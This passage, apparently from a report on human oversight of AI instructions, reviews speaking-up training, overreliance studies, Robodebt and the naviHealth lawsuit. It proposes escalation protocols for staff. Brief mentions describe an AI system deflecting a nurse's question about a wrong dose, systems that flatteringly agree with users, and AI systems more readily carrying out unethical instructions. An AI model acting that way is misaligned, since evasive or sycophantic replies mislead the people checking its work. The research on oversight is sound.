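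People expect to speak up more often than this. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave written cases of colleagues' mistakes to 1,013 Swiss cancer nurses and doctors, who said they were likely to speak up in 81% of them. The cases differed from the Canadian simulation, so the gap between 81% and 64% is only suggestive. Respondents were least willing to remind someone to disinfect their hands, and staff without managerial duties felt more uncomfortable about speaking up than managers did.

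### Trials of speaking-up training

Trials in anaesthesia have had conflicting results. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports that trainee anaesthetists challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in simulations after Pian-Smith and colleagues taught them the two-challenge rule. But O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) point out in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* that the participants knew they would get chances to practise speaking up. They may have been looking for something to object to.

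A stricter test found no benefit. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, 71 qualified anaesthetists from five Boston institutions attended a course that included a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. The researchers randomly assigned 35 to take the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to take it afterwards. In the simulation, each had reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three situations. Only about a quarter of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. A trial of this size could miss a modest improvement, but it provides no evidence that such a short workshop will change how experienced staff behave.

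The anaesthetists said afterwards that they had held back partly because they were uncertain about the problem, respected the other person's experience and feared the consequences. They also said that a set formula for speaking up helped. A protocol may therefore help someone who has already decided to object, without making that decision any easier.

In a smaller experiment, Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *U Can’t Touch This*, asked two-person anaesthesia teams to work with a doctor who deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. At first, nobody objected. Twenty teams then learned about hygiene, and eight of them also reflected on what stopped them from speaking up and practised a simple way of doing so. In a second session, those eight teams spoke up 13% more than the other twelve, though the summary of the experiment reports no significance test for the difference. Before training, participants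 rated their confidence that they would speak up at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and training did not change the rating. A trainer relying on these ratings would have overestimated the teams before training and missed any improvement afterwards.

Research on nurses has been more encouraging, but it relies mostly on self-reports. Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos in which senior staff said that they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses then discussed what stopped them and wrote plans. In their review of 14 programmes, O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that these nurses' scores on a speaking-up survey improved, as did their self-reported behaviour, while a comparison group did not change. The review also covers a course that made trainee doctors more positive about speaking up to seniors but did not significantly improve their behaviour in tests with actors. Results across the 14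 programmes were mixed.

An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014), had little behavioural evidence because most of its 26 studies used interviews or surveys. Two found that trainee doctors' behaviour improved after training, and three found that more people felt able to speak up. The review is more useful on why people keep quiet. They may doubt their own knowledge, fear the response or expect that nothing will change, and a protocol that gives them words to use cannot make a manager respond.

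### Attitudes, behaviour and accidents

Evaluations of whole courses in crew resource management look better than the trials of speaking up. Many express their results as an effect size:

*d = (average score with training − average score without training) ÷ standard deviation*

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of zero means the average trained person does better than half of untrained people, and a *d* of 1 means better than 84% of them.

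*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies from emergency and other acute medical care. Training had a small effect on attitudes (*d* = 0.22) and a large effect on behaviour (*d* = 1.25). The average trained person therefore had better attitudes than about 59% of untrained people and better teamwork behaviour than about 89%. The evidence was too limited to establish an effect on patients' health or a lasting effect on staff.

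*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 earlier evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. It also analysed participants' reactions and knowledge, but not accidents. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. It found mixed effects on behaviour and could not determine whether the training had made any of these industries safer.

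Most employers have too few major accidents to compare the numbers before and after a course, and airlines changed their aircraft and procedures over the same decades. The lack of proof that training prevents accidents is therefore not evidence that it fails. Without that proof, though, a company should not promise fewer accidents just because a course improves teamwork.

The large effect on behaviour may also include improvements in acts that are easier than objecting. Crew training teaches people to share information, divide tasks and confirm what they have heard. A team could improve at all of these while its junior members still found it hard to contradict the person in charge. The Boston trial tested objecting specifically, so it is a better guide to what a short lesson in refusing or escalating can achieve.

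### The burden on junior staff

Some researchers think the training is aimed at the wrong people. Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022) argue in *Maybe I'm not that approachable* that challenge scripts make junior staff responsible for being brave but do nothing to change how their leaders behave. In 13 simulated births at a Canadian hospital, they secretly asked the senior obstetrician to make five mistakes, which included leaving during an emergency and requesting a drug that is dangerous for a patient with asthma. The obstetricians were not rude and expected their teams to object. Most teams went along with the mistakes, and one obstetrician said it was humbling to find how easily she could push people into things they were uncomfortable with.

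Pack and colleagues conclude that leaders need more than politeness to be approachable. They can also be physically present, think aloud when they are unsure and discuss their own errors afterwards. A doctor who says "I think this is the right dose, but check me" invites objections, so a nurse needs less courage to make one.

*The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* (Taylor, Columbus and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same simulations to defend indirect speech. Staff seldom challenged the obstetrician openly, but they often hinted by stating a fact without comment, asking a question "for my own learning" or laying out equipment for the operation they thought the patient needed. Participants generally preferred this in front of a conscious patient, who might be frightened to hear the team disagree. Taylor and colleagues suggest teaching leaders to recognise such hints, rather than only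 teaching juniors to be direct.

The advice to leaders is sensible, but the simulations are also evidence against relying on hints. The obstetricians mostly recognised the hints as challenges only in the discussion afterwards, when the mistakes had already happened. Participants admitted that a tired or distracted leader could miss a hint. The flight engineer's remark about fuel was similarly indirect. Starting with a hint is reasonable when there is time to follow up, but relying on the hint alone is risky.

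How a leader hears an objection also depends on how the speaker puts it. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* (Barlow, Morse and colleagues, 2023) studied 138 Australian clinicians in 22 simulations. An actor playing a junior nurse hinted that a patient was not safe to go home. She was polite and wordy in half of the simulations and abrupt in the other half. In discussions afterwards, clinicians who had met the polite nurse mentioned 150 things that had helped them to receive the message and 106 that had got in the way. Those who had met the abrupt nurse mentioned 135 things that had helped and 155 that had got in the way.

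These are counts of comments, so they do not show that politeness led to better decisions. The clinicians also described their own difficulties, such as trying to fix the problem before they understood it and not knowing how to reply. Barlow and colleagues recommend training the people who receive objections as much as those who raise them. For an employer with an AI system, that means rehearsing with the pharmacists and shift managers who will take the calls as well as the staff who will make them.

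### Objecting to software

People have one less reason to hint when they object to an AI system's instruction, because they don't risk offending a superior. A nurse can type "This dose is too high for the patient's weight", and the patient won't overhear. Hints may also work badly with a language model. If she types "Is 140 mg usual?", she may get a general answer about typical doses instead of a check of this one. She may still fear the manager who chose the system, so the employer has to protect people who object to its instructions.

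The two-challenge rule needs another change, because the reasons for repeating a challenge to a person mostly don't apply to software. A captain may not have heard the first warning, or may have been too busy to take it in. An AI system has normally received the whole message the first time. If it then repeats the instruction in confident, well-written prose, the employee learns very little from the reply.

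Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 30% chance that a dose is wrong and asks the system to check it. If the system confirms 90% of its right doses and 80% of its wrong ones, its confirmation lowers that chance only to 28%. A pharmacist who looks at the patient's records might confirm 95% of right doses and only 10% of wrong ones. The pharmacist's confirmation would then lower the chance from 30% to about 4%.

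A system that agrees too easily causes the opposite problem. With the same figures, if the system withdraws the dose, the chance that the dose was wrong rises to only 46%, because the system sometimes gives in to objections when the dose was right. If the nurse suggests 60 mg and the system replies that she is correct, it may have copied her figure, and she could mistake her own opinion for a second one.

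Other systems have no way to receive an objection. A warehouse scanner may offer only a "confirm" button, so the worker has to accept each instruction before seeing the next. The worker then has to raise the first objection with a person.

For instructions that could do serious harm, an employer could adapt the protocol like this:

1. **Hold and ask once.** Delay the step that could do harm. Give the system the fact that conflicts with the instruction, and ask what information it used.
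2. **Call the named person.** Do this if the reply does not settle the concern with something you can check, if the system changes the instruction without explaining why, or if it cannot take questions. Say what the instruction is, what conflicts with it and what you are holding.
3. **Make the objection stronger.** If the named person brushes it aside, say "I am uncomfortable" and then "This is a safety issue", with the reason each time.
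4. **Go to the next person on the list.** Keep holding until someone with authority has dealt with the conflicting fact and confirmed, changed or cancelled the instruction.

The second step should give a name and phone number for each shift, because "tell a supervisor" leaves an anxious employee to work out whom to disturb. That person needs the authority to change the instruction and a source of information other than the system's screen.

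The employee may stop but may not substitute her own instruction, so that a mistaken objection does not lead to a new error. When waiting is dangerous, she should skip the first step and tell the named person how long the decision can wait. The protocol does not cover trivial instructions or the short list of commands to obey at once.

### An illustration: a dose of blood thinner

This example, including the hospital's rules, is invented. Ruth Dunne is a nurse on an evening shift. At 5.35 p.m. the hospital's AI system instructs her to give Mrs Ferris 140 mg of an injected blood thinner at 6 p.m. The hospital's rule for this drug is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, rounded to the nearest 10 mg. Mrs Ferris is a slight woman, and her chart shows she weighed 62 kg that morning.

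Dunne leaves the syringe in its packet and types a query. "I'm holding this dose. Mrs Ferris weighed 62 kg today, which makes it 60 mg, not 140. What weight did you use?"

The system answers within seconds. "The dose of 140 mg follows the hospital protocol for this patient's weight and kidney function. Prompt treatment is important because of her clot. Please give it at 6 p.m."

The reply is fluent and correct about the clot, but it does not answer Dunne's question about the weight, so she does not ask again. She finds the on-duty pharmacist, Peter Walsh, on the shift sheet and calls him.

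"Peter, it's Ruth Dunne on Ward 4. I'm concerned about the six o'clock blood thinner for Mrs Ferris. The system's dose is 140 mg. She weighed 62 kg this morning, so I make it 60 mg. I asked what weight it used and it just repeated the dose. I haven't given it."

"It's usually right about those," Walsh says. "Has she got a clot?"

"Yes, she has. But I'm uncomfortable giving more than twice the dose for her weight. If she bleeds, that's a safety issue. Can you check the weight somewhere other than the system?"

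"All right, keep holding it. I'll get the admission form." He comes back a minute later. "It says 137, but that's pounds. Somebody entered it as kilograms. Don't give the 140. I'll correct the weight and ask the doctor to change the order."

"It's due at six. What do I do if I haven't heard by then?"

"Call Dr Shah, she's on until eight. Don't give anything until one of us has confirmed it."

At 5.52 the doctor changes the order to 60 mg, and Walsh calls to confirm it. Dunne reads the new dose back to him, checks it against the morning's weight and gives the injection on time.

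Dunne repeated the one fact that conflicted with the instruction until someone checked it against a different record. She never had to work out why the system was wrong. Walsh's first answer was the kind of mild brush-off that stopped many of the Canadian students, but the prepared phrases gave her something to say next. If the system had replied "You're right, give 60 mg", she should still have called Walsh. The dose would have been correct, but the wrong weight would have stayed in the record and could have affected the next drug.

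Walsh might instead have found that the morning's scales were faulty and that Mrs Ferris did weigh 137 kg, though Dunne would have had reason to doubt that from looking at her. In less obvious cases, the nurse's information will sometimes be wrong. She would then give the original dose a few minutes late, and the pharmacist should thank her for calling.

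## Pauses, independent judgement and second opinions

Ruth Dunne, the nurse in the invented example, caught the wrong dose because she compared it with the chart. On a busy evening, some nurses will forget to do this, however well trained they are. A hospital can also change how the nurse decides. It could make her wait, ask for her own figure before she sees the system's, or bring in a colleague who has seen neither figure. Researchers have tested such changes mostly with AI advice that people were free to reject. Several of them reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

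### Pauses and deciding first

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes these as the origin of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In it, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal would have fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others waited 30 seconds for it, gave their own answer before seeing it, or had to click a button to see it.

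When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced one of the three obstacles. The first group answered 8% of these questions correctly and the second group 27%. But people with no AI got 49% right, so the obstacles removed only part of the harm.

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 56% without an obstacle and 57% with one. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%. The three obstacles did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over simply waiting.

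Pausing on every instruction takes a lot of time. Suppose a 30-second wait had the same effect on the system that issues 1,000 instructions, 20 of them wrong. People would wait more than eight hours in total to catch about three extra errors, and might also reject dozens of correct instructions. If they paused only on the 42 instructions with a warning sign, 12 of which are wrong, they would wait 21 minutes in total and catch about two extra errors.

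Later results are mixed. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), doctors who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis of their own were more accurate than doctors who saw it alongside the patient's details. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, apparently because they had studied the clinical information more thoroughly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

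*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts of all kinds to improve reliance on AI helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

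Deciding before seeing the AI's answer probably works best for people who can do the job unaided, as the doctors could. A nurse who knows the dosing rule can write down 60 mg before the screen shows 140 mg, but a new employee who has to guess gains little from writing the guess down.

### Separate decisions and a deciding vote

Even a person who decides first still has to choose between her own answer and the system's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a procedure in *Beyond AI advice* that takes this choice away from her:

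1. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority wins.

Let *h* be the share of cases that each person gets right and *a* the share that the AI gets right. If everyone's mistakes are independent, then:

*accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)*

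The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the procedure is right 92.8% of the time and needs the second person in 26% of cases.

To see how the procedure would handle real mistakes, Berger and colleagues combined decisions from ten existing datasets. These held more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, though barely so in one.

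The average hides a serious drawback for anyone worried about wrong instructions. The procedure was right 10.4 points more often than people with ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong.

The difference comes from how each method settles disagreements. People who disagreed with the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, but kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The second person in the procedure sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, and against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Cases that mislead an AI probably often mislead people too, so their mistakes are not independent.

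Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the stakes. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. In 100 such cases, the procedure would prevent about eight rejections of a right answer and add about 2.7 acceptances of a wrong one. In the earlier dosing example, refusing a right instruction costs 20 units and obeying a wrong one costs 100, so the hospital would save about 160 units and lose about 270, before paying the second person. At this error rate, the procedure is worthwhile only if obeying a wrong instruction is less than about three times as bad as refusing a right one. If the system were wrong in only 2% of cases and the two effects stayed the same size, the procedure would save much more than it lost, even with the nurse's costs.

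A hospital could keep the separate decisions but drop the vote, so that any disagreement would put the dose on hold until someone had checked it against another record, as the pharmacist did for Dunne. Nobody has tested this version, but it would prevent a hasty second judgement from overriding a correct first one.

This method takes a lot of work. The first person had to work out every case from scratch, and the second had to decide in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That is reasonable for a radiologist reading scans, but it would defeat the purpose of a scanner that tells a packer which shelf to go to.

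The choice of second person also matters. The least accurate third of participants were 17 points more accurate than with ordinary advice when the second person came from the most accurate third, but about one point less accurate when the second person came from the least accurate third. An employer with one excellent pharmacist should therefore reserve her for cases of disagreement. She should also decide before hearing the system's recommendation, unlike the two-person crews in Skitka's simulator, who watched the same aid together.

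### Showing the system's reasoning

A less demanding option is to show people more about the recommendation, such as how confident the system is. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 56 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid recommended turning left or right 32 times and was wrong eight times. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage.

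The students who saw the percentage followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for the others. They followed 76.2% of the correct ones, compared with 74.5%. Either difference could be due to chance. The experiment gives no evidence that seeing the percentage helped students reject wrong recommendations, though with so few students it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

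The aid's confidence percentages may have been poor guides to its accuracy. On the hardest problems, the aid was right 59% of the time and displayed 65–69% confidence. On the easiest, it was always right and displayed 75–80%. A large difference in reliability therefore looked small. The displayed confidence was also always well above 50%, which a student could reasonably take as a reason to comply every time.

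An explanation given in advance looked more promising. In an earlier experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues explained beforehand that the aid took account of the rules for passing other ships, which favour turning right. Students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in a previous study without this explanation. They followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85%. Both results were better with the explanation, but the comparison is between separate studies, and the researchers had also changed how the aid reached its recommendations.

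Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, whereas sources made them more likely to accept the right ones and less likely to accept the wrong ones.

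This is a reason for employers to display the facts behind an instruction instead of a paragraph defending it. In Dunne's case, the system's reply about the hospital protocol and the patient's clot did not help, but a line on the screen reading "weight used: 137 kg" would have exposed the mistake in seconds.

### Asking people to research the answer

An employer with more time might ask people to investigate before they accept an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 difficult questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated the chance that each of two possible answers was right, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question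 online without AI and gave a final estimate.

Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. By the end they chose the right answer about 74% of the time. They would have done as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4, and each would have saved about 16 hours.

Half of the participants also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research, but they did no better, answering 73% correctly. For the problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of these guiding questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from an older model. Those who could also read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's own accuracy of 75%.

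Participants often took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One who had accepted a wrong medical answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer". Some increase in confidence was reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 40% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should raise the chance to about 83%. If the search would expose 90% of wrong answers, the chance should rise to about 97%. People go wrong when they do a weak search but become as confident as if they had done a strong one.

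Before researching an instruction, employees should therefore ask where a mistake would show up. For a dose, that might be the admission form or the laboratory result. If they don't know where to look, or wouldn't understand what they found there, they should escalate at once instead of spending 20 minutes online. The participants were not experts in these subjects, and no group researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so specialists or people who research first might do better.

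### Early impressions and the effort of correcting

Small details of the screen people use to object can also change what they do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants either accepted the figure or marked it as wrong. The researchers varied three things at random and measured the effects on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

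- **The effort of correcting.** Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They missed more errors than the others but also raised fewer false objections. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.
- **Early impressions.** The first three figures were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This had no meaningful effect on how they judged the later ones.
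- **A bonus.** Half could win an extra £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%. This made no meaningful difference either.

The typing result is useful for designing objection procedures. If employees must supply the right answer before the system accepts an objection, some will let errors through. A nurse should be able to report that a dose looks wrong without knowing the correct dose. Asking for the correction may be sensible for a misprinted label, where a false objection wastes more than it saves.

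The result for early impressions seems to conflict with the Berlin experiments, in which seeing one wrong diagnosis made people much less likely to follow the next. Feedback may explain the difference. In one of the Berlin experiments, the experimenter made sure students knew the aid had failed. In the study of early impressions, people who accepted the first three wrong figures may never have noticed the errors, and so could not learn from them. Trainers who plant errors should therefore reveal them afterwards.

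People who had expressed more negative views of AI a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also raised more false objections. By contrast, the Greek teachers' dislike of AI grading did not make them vigilant. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so suspicion helped more often than it would in most jobs.

Knowledge mattered more than any of the three changes. Participants caught 82% of errors that involved a misspelt or invented figure, but only 31% of those that required them to understand emissions reporting rules, which a pause or a bonus cannot teach.

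### Paying for accuracy

Payment had more effect in an experiment that also penalised mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also see a language model's answers. The researchers had chosen questions that would mislead the model, so its answers were almost always wrong.

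Without payment, people who had no AI declined to answer 17–44% of the time, compared with only 1–6% for people with access to it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI gave far fewer right answers than people without it, yet rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of right answers from 7–11% to 14–17%, and the share of "I don't know" from 1–2% to 2–8%. Paid participants also asked for the AI's answer less often when they could choose whether to see it. But people without AI were right 27–33% of the time under the same payments. In the last experiment, the average paid participant with AI stood to lose about 39 cents over six questions and would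 have done better to decline them all.

The AI was nearly always wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether payment would also make people reject correct instructions. It may explain why Beck and colleagues found no effect, since their bonus went only to the top tenth and nobody lost money for a mistake. Their participants may also have been trying their best already.

The drop in "I don't know" answers is worrying because escalation often begins with someone admitting that they cannot tell whether an instruction is right. People seem to admit this much less often when an answer is already on the screen, and a small payment makes them only slightly more willing to do so. An employer who offers a bonus should reward correct decisions on both right and wrong instructions, and count a justified escalation as correct, because a bonus only for catching errors would encourage people to object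 to everything.

### Matching the step to the time available

The table below is a rough guide to which change suits which instruction. The short list of commands to obey at once should have none of these changes, except perhaps a review afterwards.

| Option | Time it takes | When the delay is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the facts behind the instruction | Seconds | Almost always, even when delay is costly |
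| Let people object without supplying the answer | Seconds | When a missed error is much worse than a false objection |
| Add a short pause | About half a minute | When a warning sign is present and waiting does little harm |
| Decide before seeing the instruction | Seconds to minutes | When the person can do the task unaided and a few minutes do little harm |
| Decide separately, with a second person for disagreements | Minutes to hours | When a qualified colleague is free and waiting costs less than a mistake |
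| Research the answer | Twenty minutes or more | When delay is cheap and the person knows where a mistake would show up |
| Pay for accuracy | None per instruction | When the employer can score decisions on both right and wrong instructions |

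## Giving people somewhere to escalate and protecting them when they do

People who spot a wrong instruction and know how to object still need someone who can change it. If nobody answers, or if objecting damages their careers, many will go back to complying despite their training. This happened in an Australian government department whose staff had objected clearly and repeatedly.

### Robodebt

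Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It relied on simple arithmetic, not AI. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that this was accurate only for people with a steady income. If the figures differed, the department raised a debt unless the person disproved the average, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. It did this even if the person had never received its letter.

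If a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, her income averaged over the year is $1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of this flaw before starting it. A Royal Commission later investigated, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services also advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law.

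Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the effects in individual cases. In early 2016 she raised her concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with an assistant director and a director. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her warning that staff were being asked to "commit a fraudulent act". In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff that the way it assessed income had not changed. Taylor emailed her to explain that it had changed dramatically. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor retired in mid-2017, and the scheme ran for two more years.

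Taylor had checked the evidence, stated the problem plainly and gone to the top of the organisation. More training in how to object would have made little difference, because nobody she reached stopped the debts.

Other staff gave up, including one who told the inquiry, in a submission quoted by Riotact (2023), "I stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong". Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, testified that staff had not been trained to review the averaging system's debts and no longer received an explanation of each one, according to The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. The Royal Commission did not assume that these accounts were typical, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to come forward.

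Concerns also stalled among senior officials and lawyers. In August 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, kept asking what would happen to the advice, but no one had a deadline for acting on it. More than a year later, nobody had finalised it and the government was still raising unlawful debts.

The Australian Public Service Commission concluded that intimidating behaviour by senior leaders discouraged staff from pointing out risks. It also warned that yearly ethics training may not be enough if it relies on obvious examples such as misusing public funds. Such examples may not prepare an honest official to recognise an unlawful calculation.

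The government had budgeted to save A$4.8 billion, but the scheme cost it about A$565 million. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. Twelve current and former officials were found to have broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. These findings came years too late to help anyone who had objected while the scheme was running.

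### The naviHealth allegations

Employers can also discourage objections more directly, by punishing people who depart from a prediction. naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, developed an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. In a US lawsuit, patients and their families allege that the company set employees a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated, even when a patient needed more care (*First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2024).

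UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. A federal judge has allowed part of the case to proceed, and *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, reports that the court refused to narrow the search for evidence. The complaint's account of the target and the dismissals relies largely on reporting by STAT, a health news outlet, so internal documents could considerably strengthen or weaken that account.

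If the target existed, it left very little room for judgement. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, describe a patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days, and one per cent of that is about four hours. Even if the target applied to an employee's average, she could approve an extra week for one patient only by shortening other patients' stays or missing the target.

The complaint's best-known claim, that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, is weaker. It is based on how often patients win when they appeal a denial, but the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The success rate is a good reason to investigate the other 998 denials, but it does not establish that 90% of them were wrong.

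A company that sets such a target cannot solve the problem with a course on speaking up. Its employees, like the nurse who could be fired for refusing a correct dose, would still have to weigh each patient's needs against their own jobs.

### Paying to object

People will accept some personal loss to stop an unethical instruction if they can see that objecting works. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (2026), using another version of the die-roll task. In the study, 600 people told either a human or an AI system how far to put profit above accuracy when reporting die rolls. Dishonest reports could cost a charity money.

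The researchers then showed instructions to 300 observers, who could pay to flag an instruction. Flagging took away the instructor's gain and gave it to the charity. Observers were more likely to flag more unethical instructions. Whether an instruction was addressed to a human or an AI system made no difference.

In one experiment, people gave more unethical instructions to AI systems than to other people, and the AI systems were more likely to carry them out. But observers also flagged more of the instructions to AI systems, only because more of those were unethical. The extra flagging fully offset the additional harm from using AI.

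The instructions came from people, so the experiment does not show how readily employees would report an AI manager. Observers also had advantages that Taylor lacked. They saw the instruction itself, knew exactly what they would lose by flagging it and could be sure that the flag would take effect. They did not have to face the instructor at work the next day. The result is therefore encouraging mainly for employers who can make objecting effective and ensure that employees lose little by it.

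A simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose an employee would accept a personal loss of up to 10 units to be certain of preventing a particular harm. If she would lose 5 units by objecting, it is worthwhile to her when it has at least a 50% chance of success. If she would lose 50, she will stay silent even when she is certain to succeed. If she believes that nobody reads objections, she will stay silent even when she would lose only 1.

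### What an escalation route needs

An employer can design the route before the training starts, so that the course can teach people to use it. It needs six parts:

- **A named person.** As in the protocol for objecting, each shift has one, who can check something other than the system's screen. This person also needs a deputy, and should have no target for how many instructions go through.
- **A response time.** The limit depends on how long the instruction can safely wait. It might be ten minutes for a dose and one day for next month's rota. If the time runs out, the call passes to the deputy.
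- **Power to suspend the instruction.** The named person can stop it for one patient, or stop all instructions of that type, without first persuading the department that bought the system.
- **A default while waiting.** Employees know in advance what to do until someone answers. They usually hold any step that they cannot undo and carry on with the rest. For a few urgent treatments, where waiting is also dangerous, doctors should set the default beforehand.
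- **A written answer.** The person who objected learns what the named person checked, what they decided and why. Two sentences are usually enough.
- **A record that reaches whoever maintains the system.** It contains the instruction, the conflicting fact and the outcome. The maintainer has to reply with a correction or a reason for leaving the system as it is.

The written answer is easy to neglect, especially when the objection was wrong. A nurse who hears nothing will not know whether she prevented an overdose or misread a chart, so she cannot learn from the objection. She may also conclude, as some Robodebt staff did, that objecting is pointless. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that managers have processes for reviewing and responding to feedback from frontline staff, and consult those staff while designing new programmes.

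The record matters because correcting one error doesn't fix its cause. In the invented case of Ruth Dunne, the pharmacist corrected one patient's weight. If the hospital's admission software accepts pounds in a field meant for kilograms, the same error will happen with another patient. A maintainer who receives three reports of the error can fix the form.

Employees also need another way to escalate when the named person is part of the problem. Taylor's first five contacts were all inside the department that needed the scheme to succeed. The Australian Public Service Commission recommends a process that lets people escalate concerns outside their usual reporting line. A hospital could use its patient safety office, and a small firm could use an outside adviser.

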